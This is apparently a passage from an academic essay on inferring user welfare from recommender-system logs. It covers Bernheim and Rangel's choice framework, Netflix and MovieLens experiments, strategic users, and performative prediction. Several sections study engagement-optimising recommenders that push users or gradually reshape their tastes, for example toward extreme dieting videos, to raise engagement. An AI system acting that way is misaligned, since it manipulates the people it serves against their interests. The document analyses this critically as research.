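The log can also omit some of the conditions under which people choose, and this is harder to notice. The user in the running example ranks the documentary (f), the clips (c) and stopping (s) as f > s > c in the afternoon, f > c > s on a static page at night, and c > f > s at night with autoplay on. Suppose the platform rewards its recommender for minutes watched and lets it choose between the two night pages. The static page leads to a fifty-minute documentary and autoplay leads to two hours of clips, so the recommender soon serves only the autoplay page. Sometimes one of the items is unavailable, so the log eventually covers every menu of the three options. In this log the user always picks the clips when they are available and otherwise picks the documentary, so c P* f P* s.

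This log meets all the framework's formal conditions. Every menu occurs, the user always picks something, and no choice conflicts with another. But on the two occasions missing from the log, the user prefers the documentary to the clips.

A platform with a different objective would get a different ranking from the same person. If the user rates the documentary above the clips, a system rewarded for ratings will settle on the static page.

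| What the platform rewards | Night page it serves | Ranking in its log |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | Autoplay | c P* f P* s |
| Ratings | Static | f P* c P* s |
| Nothing (it picks the page at random) | Both | f P* s and c P* s, with f and c unranked |

Each of the first two platforms concludes that the user unambiguously prefers what it was already promoting. This conclusion requires only Bernheim and Rangel's result that P* ranks more pairs as G shrinks. An analyst may shrink G after testing the choices, for instance by showing that the user had forgotten the documentary. Here the recommender shrank G by pursuing its objective, without any such test.

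A log's consistency is therefore poor evidence that the log is a good guide to welfare. The index that Bouacida and Martin used on grocery purchases is higher when predictions are precise and correct, so the autoplay-only platform would get a perfect score and the platform that picks pages at random would get a lower one.

Bernheim and Rangel did not mean G to include only the choice situations in the log, so the designer needs to know what users would do on pages that the platform has stopped serving. Reweighting the log cannot provide that information.

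A platform can also erase a ranking by adding a screen. The user prefers the documentary to stopping under all three conditions, so f P* s holds. If the platform builds a page that puts the documentary behind four layers of settings, the user may stop instead. If that happens and the page counts, the documentary and stopping become unranked. P* can therefore constrain a platform only if whoever decides which screens count does so for reasons unrelated to the platform's objective.

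Few systems show the same kind of page every time, as the one in the example does. Netflix's recommender, for instance, shows some titles at random to learn. If one night in a hundred has a static page, the log will contain a few choices of the documentary over the clips, which is enough that c P* f no longer holds. But an analyst who drops unusual choices as noise will drop these, even though they are unusual only because the recommender rarely shows a static page.

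### What a recommendation adds to an option

Recommendations account for about 80% of viewing on Netflix, according to Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. In their model a title has a true utility U for each user, and recommending it adds a bonus b to its appeal when the user chooses. Doing something other than watching is worth 0. Suppose U is −1 and b is 2. Without the recommendation the user leaves the title alone, and with it the title's appeal is 1, so they watch. Whether they are better off depends on what the bonus stands for:

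- The recommendation may simply push the user, for instance by filling the screen. The title is still worth −1 to them, so they lose 1.
- It may save them a search. If the title is worth 1 once it is playing but would take 2 units of effort to find, the recommendation makes them better off by 1.
- It may inform them. If they wrongly expected the title to be worth −1 and it is really worth 1, they again gain 1.

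The log entry is the same in all three cases. Bernheim and Rangel's distinction between options and conditions does not separate the cases, because one recommendation can change both. The menu depends on the information available to the person, so a recommendation that gives them new information changes the menu, while one that only pushes them toward an option changes just the ancillary condition. An analyst who compares choices with and without the recommendation may therefore be comparing choices from two different menus.

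An experiment by Aridor and colleagues shows that changing a recommender can change what users choose. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix froze the recommender for some of 8.5 million subscribers and gave the rest every improvement its engineers released. The improved system recommended fewer of the most popular titles and more moderately popular ones, and viewing shifted in the same direction. Hours watched rose by 0.37%, plays by 0.62% and the number of different titles played by 1.2%.

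Aridor and colleagues treat higher engagement as the key test of whether the new recommendations serve users better, because users play a title only if they prefer it to doing something else. In their model, though, that preference includes the bonus. Suppose b is still 2, a user's best available title is worth −1, and the current hit is worth −2.5. The old system recommends the hit, which has an appeal of −0.5 with the bonus, so the user does something else. The new system correctly identifies the user's best title, which has an appeal of 1, and the user watches it. The recommendation is more accurate and engagement is higher, but the user is worse off if the bonus only influences the choice without adding to welfare.

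The experiment offers some evidence against this bleak reading. Users with the improved system watched 1.3% more titles to the end or past thresholds of 15, 30 or 45 minutes, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. If the system had pushed them into titles they disliked, they would probably have abandoned them. But the share of plays that reached 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share that earned a positive rating. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra plays were marginal titles that users would otherwise have skipped. When they accounted for this, they could not tell whether the average match had improved or worsened. None of these measures covers what users would otherwise have done with the time.

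Zielnicki and colleagues had already estimated a larger model of the same kind, using 35 days of viewing by two million American subscribers. It includes separate bonuses for the large title at the top of the page, the first 25 recommendations and the first 100. The recommender's random exploration creates differences in exposure among users and titles that it represents as similar, and the model uses these differences to separate the bonuses from users' tastes. In the model, recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they play it.

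They then ask why people who are recommended a title are so much more likely to play it than an average user who is not. About 51% of the gap is because the recommender picks people who were more likely to play the title anyway. Another 7% is the effect the recommendation would have on anyone, and the remaining 42% is because the people it picks respond more strongly to the recommendation.

The model behind that last figure gives everyone the same bonus, so responses differ only because some users were already closer to playing the title. The figure therefore doesn't show that the system finds the people to whom its advice is most useful. In a simplified version with one title, a bonus that triples the odds raises one user's probability of playing it from 1% to about 3%, and another's from 10% to 25%. The second user responds much more, whether the bonus works by informing users or by pushing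 them. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about users' welfare, because the implications for welfare depend on the mechanism behind the bonus.

An earlier field experiment, reported in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022), separates some of the mechanisms. It used MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three matched groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. Films in the second appeared only in surveys, which showed the title and poster and asked what the user expected to think of the film. The site neither recommended films from the third group nor asked about them in surveys.

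Over six months, the 1,006 participants watched about 1.2% of the films in the third group, 1.4% of those that appeared only in surveys and 3.0% of those the site could recommend. Bringing a film to someone's attention therefore accounts for only a small part of the effect. Recommending a film raised the chance that a user opened its details page from 1.2% to 5.7%, but the surveys did not. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction.

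This is good evidence that recommendations inform people on MovieLens, but information may not explain all of the remaining effect, because recommended films were also displayed prominently on the home page. The participants were volunteers who had each rated more than a hundred films, on a site with nothing to gain from keeping them there. In a feed that plays the next clip automatically, recommendations have much less scope to inform users and much more to push them into watching.

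### A catalogue nobody can know

Taken literally, the information test would exclude almost every choice on a large platform. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, note that users choose from thousands of films on Netflix and billions of videos on YouTube, and are often unaware of most of them. If the whole catalogue counts as the user's options, every YouTube user misunderstands their options, and there is almost always another video they would have liked better. A designer cannot instead use the choices of similar people who understand their options, because nobody understands the whole catalogue.

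A weaker test treats a choice as evidence only about the items on the screen. If a user picks clips when a documentary is shown beside them, the choice is evidence about both. This test keeps most choices, but it provides no information about a documentary ranked 40,000th, and the recommender still decides which items the user compares.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, offer a way to find out which options a person noticed. They imagine a shopper who likes t best, then x, then z, then y, but who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which holds two products. The shop always puts y and z in that aisle when it has them. The boxes for x and y are too big to share an aisle, and t goes in the first aisle only if there is space left after everything else has been placed. Whenever y is in stock, x is in the second aisle, so the shopper never picks x when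 y is available. P* ranks one option above another when the second is never chosen while the first is available, so it ranks y above x, although the shopper prefers x.

Their method recovers the right preference order from how the shopper's choices change when products sell out. With all four in stock, the shopper finds y and z in the first aisle and takes z. When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and the shopper takes x. When z sells out too, t moves in and the shopper takes t. If removing a product changes the choice, the shopper must have noticed that product and preferred the original choice to it. So the shopper prefers z to y and x to z, and therefore x to y.

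Masatlioglu and colleagues' method assumes that removing something a person hasn't noticed leaves what they do notice unchanged. The first page of a fixed ranking satisfies this assumption, since withdrawing the video in position 300 doesn't affect it. But a recommender that keeps learning may violate it. If the platform withdraws that video on the same night that it retrains its model, and the first page changes so that the user picks something new, the analyst will wrongly conclude that the user had noticed video 300 and rejected it. The method is therefore reliable only for data from a period when the ranking rule stayed the same.

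A more practical test for large catalogues asks whether users have a fair idea of what they would find if they kept looking. Someone who correctly expects another ten minutes of searching to turn up nothing much better can choose soundly without knowing a single title they have missed. Even a fair idea can be too vague to act on, however. In Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar's model, an unseen item is worth

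expected value − ½ × γ × variance

to the user, where γ measures their dislike of risk and the variance measures how unsure they are. Let γ be 1. If the user expects the documentary to be worth 6 with a variance of 10, they treat it as worth 1, and choose clips that they know to be worth 2. A trailer that cuts the variance to 2 without changing the expected value would raise the documentary to 5. The user had misunderstood nothing when they chose the clips, so the choice passes the test. It is still weak evidence that the clips are better for them, and a designer has good reason to show the trailer and see what they choose then.

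### Randomising what users see

A platform can fill in some missing menus by showing them at random, but it can't cover them all. If two million users each saw one random menu of three Netflix titles every day for a year, they would cover at most 1.3% of the possible menus, and nearly every menu shown would have a choice from only one user. Randomisation works better when it targets a particular gap. For example, if the log contains a cycle among three items, the platform can show those three together.

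A platform also needs to randomise the conditions in which users choose. If it picks titles at random but always plays them automatically, it will still find c P* f in the running example, and the larger dataset will make that finding more convincing.

The engagement lost to random recommendations depends on how much of the page is random. Zielnicki and colleagues' model implies that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix chose all its recommendations at random. If it did so for 1% of users, total engagement would fall by about 0.16%, all of it among those users. MovieLens randomised only among films that it predicted each user would like, and Aridor and colleagues found no sign that participants watched less than users who had declined to take part. However, this method yields no evidence about films that the system wrongly predicted a user would not like.

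Random exposure can also show what an item displaces. In a five-week Netflix experiment with about a million users in each of eight groups, Zielnicki and colleagues made some categories more prominent and others less so, then measured how viewing shifted. Suppose a platform demotes clips and the share of users watching them falls by 10 points, with 4 points switching to documentaries and 6 to watching nothing. Then 60% of the lost clip viewing had been displacing time away from the platform. Netflix's model predicted such shifts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and measured values.

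Randomisation shows what changes people's behaviour but doesn't always show why. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* proves that if a common model of differing tastes can explain a set of purchases, so can a model in which everyone has the same tastes but ignores goods above some price, which varies from person to person. The two explanations imply different welfare losses when a price rises. Likewise, a user who stops watching documentaries after the recommender moves them down the page may have stopped noticing them, or may never have cared enough about them to scroll.

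### Showing the same menu in different ways

If a platform regularly offers the same options with autoplay on and off, its log will contain the conflicting choices that the optimiser had removed. The documentary and the clips then become unranked, instead of c P* f. The resulting ranking is less complete, but it no longer depends on which page held people longest. The log would still lack choices made in the afternoon, and to include them the platform would have to ask users at four o'clock what they want to watch that night.

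Somebody must also decide which presentations to test. If the list includes screens built to confuse people, almost every pair will end up unranked. If engineers can choose the list after seeing the results, they can obtain the ranking they want. Fixing the list before the experiment prevents this, but somebody must still judge which screens are too confusing to include.

Most people also watch a film only once, so a user who saw the documentary on Monday doesn't face the same menu on Tuesday, and the platform has to compare different users. Suppose 70% of one random group pick the clips with autoplay on, and 40% of another pick them with it off. At least 30% of users would then choose differently on the two pages, but the platform can't tell which ones, and P* depends on what each person would choose on both.

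### Asking what users expect

To apply the information test, a platform has to know what users believed before they chose. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to collect these beliefs continuously. From March 2023 to May 2024, a row on the MovieLens home page showed each user eight films. Users who hadn't seen a film could predict the rating they would give it, from half a star to five stars, and rate their certainty from 1 to 5.

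Such answers help to separate users who avoid documentaries because they know they dislike them from users who are unsure. They also help to predict what a person would choose without a recommendation. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar propose measuring a recommendation's value by how much better off the user is with it than with what they would have chosen otherwise. By this measure, recommending something the user was going to watch anyway has no value, even if the prediction is accurate and the user watches for a long time.

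Users seem to predict reasonably well how much they will like a film. In the earlier MovieLens experiment, their predicted ratings matched, on average, the ratings they gave after watching. But people watch the films they expect to like, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether their low predictions are accurate. A mistaken low prediction would keep a user from a documentary they would have loved.

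The main drawback of surveying users is limited coverage. The researchers began with a pool of roughly 10,000 films and cut it to about 1,100 after four months, after seeing how often people responded. The pool favoured popular films, and people who answered may differ from those who didn't, although the dataset records every unanswered request so that others can check. Asking about a film also exposes users to it mildly, as shown by the small rise in viewing for the survey-only films. A predicted star rating covers only the film. To judge an evening spent watching clips, a platform would have to ask users how long they expect to stay and how they expect to feel in the morning.

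*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* notes that some researchers use evidence other than choices to decide between models that fit the same choices. Users' beliefs could serve this purpose for the recommendation bonus. For the title with a true utility of −1 and a bonus of 2, the platform could ask the user, before and after recommending it, how much they would enjoy it once it was playing compared with whatever else they might do. If the answer rises from below zero to above it, the recommendation has informed them, though perhaps wrongly. If it was above zero all along, the recommendation has probably saved them a search. If it stays below zero and they watch anyway, neither explanation works, and the platform has good reason to think that it pushed them into watching.

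## When recommendations change the user's later choices

Asking users the same question before and after a recommendation shows whether it informed them, as long as they judge by the same standards both times. The other methods also assume a stable choice rule, so that the same situation would lead to the same pick each time. P* compares a choice made in March with one made in September, and the enrichment model estimates a single figure per item from a long run of clicks and ratings. If the rule changed between March and September, a reversal may only show that the user has become a different sort of viewer.

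Recommendations can change how a user later chooses. Agarwal and Brown, in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a user whose pick from a menu depends partly on what they have already engaged with on the platform. Such a user could choose differently on two evenings with the same menu, hour and autoplay setting because of what they engaged with in last month's feed. Users can also deliberately choose differently when they expect the system to learn from their choices.

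### Learning, habit and changed values

After a month of recommended documentaries, a user may choose documentaries more often for several reasons. One is that they have learned that they enjoy them. In that case, their tastes have not changed but their later choices are better informed, so the information test favours the later choices. If a user instead comes to believe a false claim in a dieting video, they choose with less understanding than before, and the test favours their earlier choices.

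Habit can change a user's later choices without changing the user's beliefs. Past viewing makes further viewing more attractive for a while, as it did for participants in the time-limit experiment. Bernheim treats hunger as part of the option because it changes the experience of eating. By the same reasoning, watching clips with the habit and watching them without it are two options, and a user can want only the first without conflict. But to judge whether acquiring the habit was good for the user, an analyst would have to compare whole plans, such as a month of clips and the craving that follows against a month without either.

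Sometimes a user's values have changed even though they have no new information and the habit has faded. The corrections for information and habit don't apply to this change.

A platform could estimate the effects of information, habit and changed values by experiment. Suppose 20% of new users pick the documentary from a plain page, and 50% do after a month of documentary recommendations. In a second random group, which sees only accurate trailers, 30% pick it. A third group gets the month of recommendations and then spends a month away from the app, after which 40% pick it. Information then accounts for 10 points of the 30-point rise, a fading habit for another 10, and changed values for the remaining 10. The estimate for changed values is probably too high, because users learn things from watching documentaries that they can't learn from trailers.

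In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to distinguish changes of values that people would endorse on reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation. They argue that a bare preference ordering can't make this distinction because it doesn't include the reasons behind the preferences. They propose a richer way of representing values, which they acknowledge is still mostly theoretical. They also need to specify whether the reflection is done by the user as they were before the change or after it, since someone converted to extreme dieting by months of videos may endorse the conversion.

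### Forecasting a change of taste

An engineer who wants to avoid harmful changes in users' tastes has to foresee them before releasing the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on old logs to predict such changes. The model estimates a user's tastes at the next step from what the platform showed and what the user picked. Nobody observes tastes directly, so the engineer has to assume how tastes determine what users pick. To test a new recommender, the engineer has it choose what to show, uses the model to simulate the user's pick, adds the pick to the history and repeats.

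Carroll and colleagues consider two patterns fairly safe, though they do not try to define a good change. Either the user keeps their initial tastes, or their tastes drift as they would under a recommender that chooses at random. They then train a system to maximise the sum of three scores for the user's picks, based on the user's current tastes, their initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows averages for simulated users.

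| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead for all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned for engagement achieved the most engagement by shifting users toward tastes that were easier to serve. What they ended up watching had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. Adding the other two scores prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

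Carroll and colleagues simulated these users and deliberately made some tastes more rewarding for the recommender than others, so the results don't show how often real recommenders do this. When the researchers trained the engagement system on the learned model and used the same model to evaluate it, they estimated its total over the three scores at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. The model still ranked the systems correctly, but the overestimate is worrying because the engagement system is the one it was supposed to flag.

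Random recommendations are not a neutral baseline either, because they reflect the mix of content in the catalogue. If a tenth of the catalogue is extreme dieting videos, a user who drifts towards dieting on a random feed counts as having drifted naturally.

### Which self should judge

Even a designer who could predict perfectly how recommendations will change a user would still have to decide which of the user's tastes matter, the earlier or the later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for a system whose user's preferences can change. It describes the user by several reward functions, each of which scores every action from one state of mind. It calls a case "normatively ambiguous" when no course of action is best under all of these functions.

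Recommenders that plan for long-run engagement evaluate each moment by the user's tastes at that moment. In one of the paper's examples, Bob would rate his first conspiracy video at −100, but seeing it changes his tastes so that he rates every later one at +100. The total over three or more videos is positive, so the system recommends them.

Bob changes in a single jump. A user whom a platform leads from cookery to extreme dieting by degrees may welcome every step. Suppose there are three kinds of video and three states of mind, with these invented values for a week of each kind:

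| State of mind | Cookery | Calorie counting | Extreme dieting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 5 | 6 | −10 |
| Counter | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Dieter | −2 | 4 | 9 |

The user starts as a cook, and each week's viewing moves them one step towards what they watched. Without the recommender, they would watch cookery for two weeks. Then a friend would start a diet, and the user would become a calorie counter and watch calorie counting for the next two weeks. The next table gives the best four weeks of viewing by each standard.

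| Who judges | Best four weeks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self | Counting throughout | 24 |
| Each week's own self | Counting, then three weeks of extreme dieting | 31 |
| The later self | Extreme dieting throughout | 36 |
| The self without the system | Two weeks of counting, two of extreme dieting | 26 |
| All three selves, who must each do at least as well as without the system | Counting throughout | Cook 24, counter 24, dieter 16 |

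Judging each week by the user's preferences that week leads to extreme dieting, although the user never takes a step they dislike at the time. A system that looked only one week ahead would follow the same path, so short-sightedness doesn't prevent this. Judging every week by the later self's preferences is even worse, because the system then recommends the extreme videos from week one. The dieter, looking back, is glad of them, and the cook's −10 no longer counts.

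The preferences a user would have had without the recommender are not a safe standard, even though the platform had no part in forming them. A calorie counter prefers extreme dieting to counting, so this standard approves the extreme videos from week three, even though the user would not have watched any without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, arguing that tastes that develop without a system's influence can still favour being influenced by it.

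Judging by the earlier self's preferences stops the slide at calorie counting, which seems right. But the earlier self can judge later selves too harshly. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man achieves his great ancient ambition of becoming a poet and then hates it. A system loyal to that ambition would keep encouraging him to write. The earlier self can also be wrong about what it will come to love. Suppose cookery, calorie counting and extreme dieting were replaced with holiday videos, phrasebook Spanish and Spanish novels, with every number unchanged. The same standard would now keep the user from the novels, and many people would side with the later self. Since the numbers are identical, a designer could not use the record of preferences to tell the two cases apart.

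Requiring agreement among all the selves avoids favouring any of them. In the example, this rule permits the first step, which even the cook likes, and blocks the second. It often permits much less. If the cook valued a week of counting at 4 instead of 6, they would veto any extra week of it, and the counter and the dieter would veto any extra week of cookery. The platform could then only reproduce what the user would have watched without it. Carroll and colleagues find that in several of their examples, including Bob's, requiring unanimity prevents the system from doing anything.

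Both of the standards that stop the slide also require the platform to keep a record of what the user wanted as a cook. If it measures the "earlier self" afresh each month, it will find a cook who wants calorie counting, then a calorie counter who wants extreme dieting. The unanimity standard fails in the same way if the platform drops selves the user is unlikely to return to. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining need not help, because a user who has already changed may ask to stay that way.

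They conclude that there may be no correct objective for people whose preferences change. They are cautiously hopeful about finding acceptable compromises, since people manage to help one another without settling what the correct objective is.

### Treating history as a condition of choice

With P*, the analyst can avoid choosing which of the user's selves should count. The analyst treats what the user has already seen as another ancillary condition, alongside the hour and autoplay. The choice rule is then stable again, because it covers every history and the recommender only moves the user from one condition to another. The theorems still hold if the analyst can say what the user would pick from each menu after at least one history.

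In the dieting example, calorie counting ranks above cookery because the user prefers it in all three states of mind. Extreme dieting is not ranked against either, so P* cannot be used to judge whether the last step helps or harms the user.

When the user from the running example is new and planning in the afternoon, they rank the documentary first, stopping second and the clips last. Suppose that after three months of clips they can no longer sit through fifty minutes of anything, and even in the afternoon they rank the clips first, stopping second and the documentary last. Every pair has reversed, so P* no longer ranks any of the three options, even though the user made neither ranking under autoplay or late at night. A platform can produce many other histories, and each one can remove rankings from P* but cannot add any.

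Each user has only one history of recommendations. To estimate what a user would have chosen after three months of documentary recommendations, the analyst has to look at similar users whose feeds differed at random.

An analyst who wants a finer ranking needs a reason to exclude some histories. If the dieter falsely believes that week-long fasts are harmless, the information test excludes the dieter's choices. This alone doesn't change the ranking in the example, because the counter also prefers extreme dieting. The ranking becomes complete only if the counter was misinformed too. Then only the cook's choices remain, and they rank counting first, cookery second and extreme dieting last. If the dieter and the counter both understood the risks and came to value thinness more, the information test excludes neither.

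### Skipping a video one enjoys

Users also influence the recommender through what they choose to watch. Imagine someone who likes a cat video but expects that watching it will fill their feed with cats. The video is worth 3 to them, and the clip they would see instead is worth 2. If they watch the cat video, the next twenty clips will all be cats, worth 1 each by then. If they skip it, they will see the other clip and then twenty mixed clips worth 1.5 each. Watching yields 3 + 20 = 23 and skipping yields 2 + 30 = 32, so they skip. The log records a dislike of the cat video, although the user liked it and skipped it only to get a better feed.

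Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave this way, using a music player they built. They analysed 657 participants, who each listened for two five-minute sessions. The songs were random throughout, so any differences in behaviour had to come from what participants believed. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, and half thought the researchers were studying the public's taste. Before the second session, the researchers told one random group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third nothing.

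People in the likes group rated an average of 11.7 songs in that session, compared with 6.4 in the listening-time group. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song.

Participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the listening-time group gave fewer likes than the group that was told nothing, even though the listening-time instructions never mentioned likes. This answers the objection well for the effect of information, but the evidence that people were planning for future recommendations is weaker. If they were, the description of the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations from it, and the researchers found no clear sign of this. The promise of recommendations may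 also have made people take the task more seriously.

The experiment also does not show that participants hid their tastes, since someone who gives more likes may be reporting their tastes more fully. The evidence that people skip content they enjoy comes from the survey afterwards, in which nearly half of participants said they strategise on real platforms. Some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it, and others said they used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, also found in a large online survey that people choose content partly to influence what they get later.

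Strategic behaviour by users can benefit both them and the platform. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) models a platform that uses clicks to decide which of two collections to recommend from. A user who clicks on everything they like, including a few comedy videos that are untypical of their taste, makes it harder for the platform to tell which collection suits them better. By ignoring those videos, the user gets the better collection, and the platform gains too.

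Haupt and colleagues are less optimistic. In their model, the platform commits to a way of recommending, observes a new user's first choices and then personalises. According to Cen and colleagues' summary, users exaggerate their differences from other kinds of user, and this particularly affects minorities. A jazz lover might avoid a pop song they like for fear of getting nothing but pop. A talk abstract from the Linde Institute lists three remedies from this work. The platform can rely on what it already knows about users' preferences, promise not to base recommendations on content that everybody likes, or begin with items that are somewhat personalised but still likely to please.

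### Better evidence, or only harder to read?

There is a case for giving strategic choices extra weight. A user who skips a tempting cat video so that the recommender will show fewer of them is expressing a view about what it should show next, which is the decision the recommender has to make. The skip resembles an advance choice, but the user makes it while the temptation is in front of them and gives up something they want to watch. Adding a video to a watchlist doesn't require giving up anything.

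But the skip may not help if the user misunderstands the algorithm. If the platform ignores skips and counts only likes, the user has missed a video they enjoy without changing their later recommendations. If they could have known this and would have watched the video had they known, the skip meets both parts of Bernheim's definition of a mistake, so the information test excludes it. The engineer can also misread the skip by recording a choice between feeds as a choice between videos. Removing a bias from the user's behaviour would not correct this error, because it lies in the engineer's description of the options.

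The platform can't tell a strategic skip from an ordinary one using the log, but it can give users buttons to make the difference clear. One could mean "I enjoyed this" and another "show me fewer like it". The user could then watch the cat video, press both and get the mixed feed, which by the figures above would be worth 33 to them instead of 32. This works only if the platform responds to the buttons as described and users believe that it will.

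The music experiment also implies that what a like reveals depends on how the user thinks the algorithm works. A like from someone who thinks the platform mainly counts listening time probably signals stronger feeling than one from a user trying to train it. When a platform changes its algorithm, or only its public description of it, the same action may therefore mean something different. An engineer who pools likes from before and after the change is combining choices made under two different rules.

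In a survey of 100 users reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 said they had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. Some users join campaigns to promote creators they believe the algorithm suppresses. The paper models a platform that learns only the strongest patterns in its users' ratings. In an invented example, a hundred users rate a popular book at 1, and sixteen others rate a niche book at 1. The strengths of these two patterns, called singular values, are √100 = 10 and √16 = 4. If the platform ignores patterns with strengths below 5, it learns nothing about the sixteen. If fifty of the hundred also rate the niche book at 0.9, the weaker pattern's strength rises to about 5.3, and the platform can recommend the niche book to the sixteen while still recommending the popular one to the fifty.

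Fedorova and colleagues prove that such a campaign can improve recommendations for the minority without making anyone else's worse. The campaign also increases engagement, so a platform that wants engagement benefits too. In simulations with data from the book site Goodreads, recommendations for readers of niche books improved significantly and overall accuracy barely changed. The fifty inflated ratings are sincere choices, but they express concern for other readers, so a designer would be mistaken to count them as evidence of what the fifty enjoy. Deleting them as noise would still harm the sixteen.

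### Predictions that make themselves true

Both kinds of instability matter for the usual defence of recommenders, which is that they estimate users' preferences and find items that satisfy them. Khosrowi and Beck call this a welfare-consequentialist justification because it measures how good an outcome is for someone by how well it satisfies their preferences. They argue that the justification is defective because research on recommenders lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have overtaken. They also raise several connected challenges that lead them to question whether recommenders have any genuine information about welfare-relevant preferences. They propose an interdisciplinary research programme to supply the missing foundations.

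*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) uses "performativity" to mean a prediction's influence on the thing it predicts, which can make the prediction come true or fail. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) describes predictive systems that steer the world towards some outcomes and away from others.

A recommender could do this to the user in the running example. Suppose it predicts that they will prefer clips and shows them clips for three months, after which they choose clips 80% of the time. If it had predicted and shown documentaries instead, they would have chosen those 80% of the time. Either forecast would have proved accurate, so its accuracy is not evidence that the user had the preference beforehand. A few static pages would have exposed the error in the autoplay-only log, because that user's preferences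 had not changed. In this case they have changed, so a static page in the fourth month would confirm the forecast.

Khosrowi and Beck's criticism is justified for the engagement formula, which contains no theory of welfare. It is less justified for the enrichment model and Kleinberg and colleagues' model of overlong sessions, which both explicitly define which preferences count. But these two models also treat the user's underlying values as fixed, so self-fulfilling predictions are a problem for them too.

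Defenders of recommenders can reply that people have always shaped one another's tastes. Brown points out that friends, guidebooks and parents help make us who we are, and argues that recommenders can do some good in the same way, by prompting users to question their identity. Carroll and colleagues list advertising, political campaigns, therapy and education among the established ways of influencing people. If outside influence disqualified a preference, hardly any preferences would count, and no theory of welfare based on choice could work.

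The reply is right that influence is not wrong in itself and that it comes in degrees. A feed may influence people more often and more individually than a friend does, and Brown adds that advice helps most when we understand the reasons for it, which opaque systems rarely give. But advertising shares some of these features, so they do not make recommenders unique.

The reply doesn't justify inferring welfare from later choices. If an advertising campaign makes people want a new drink, the sales can show that the campaign worked, but not that the drinkers are better off than if they had never wanted it. The same applies when a platform teaches someone to want clips and then cites the clips they watch as proof that it served them well.
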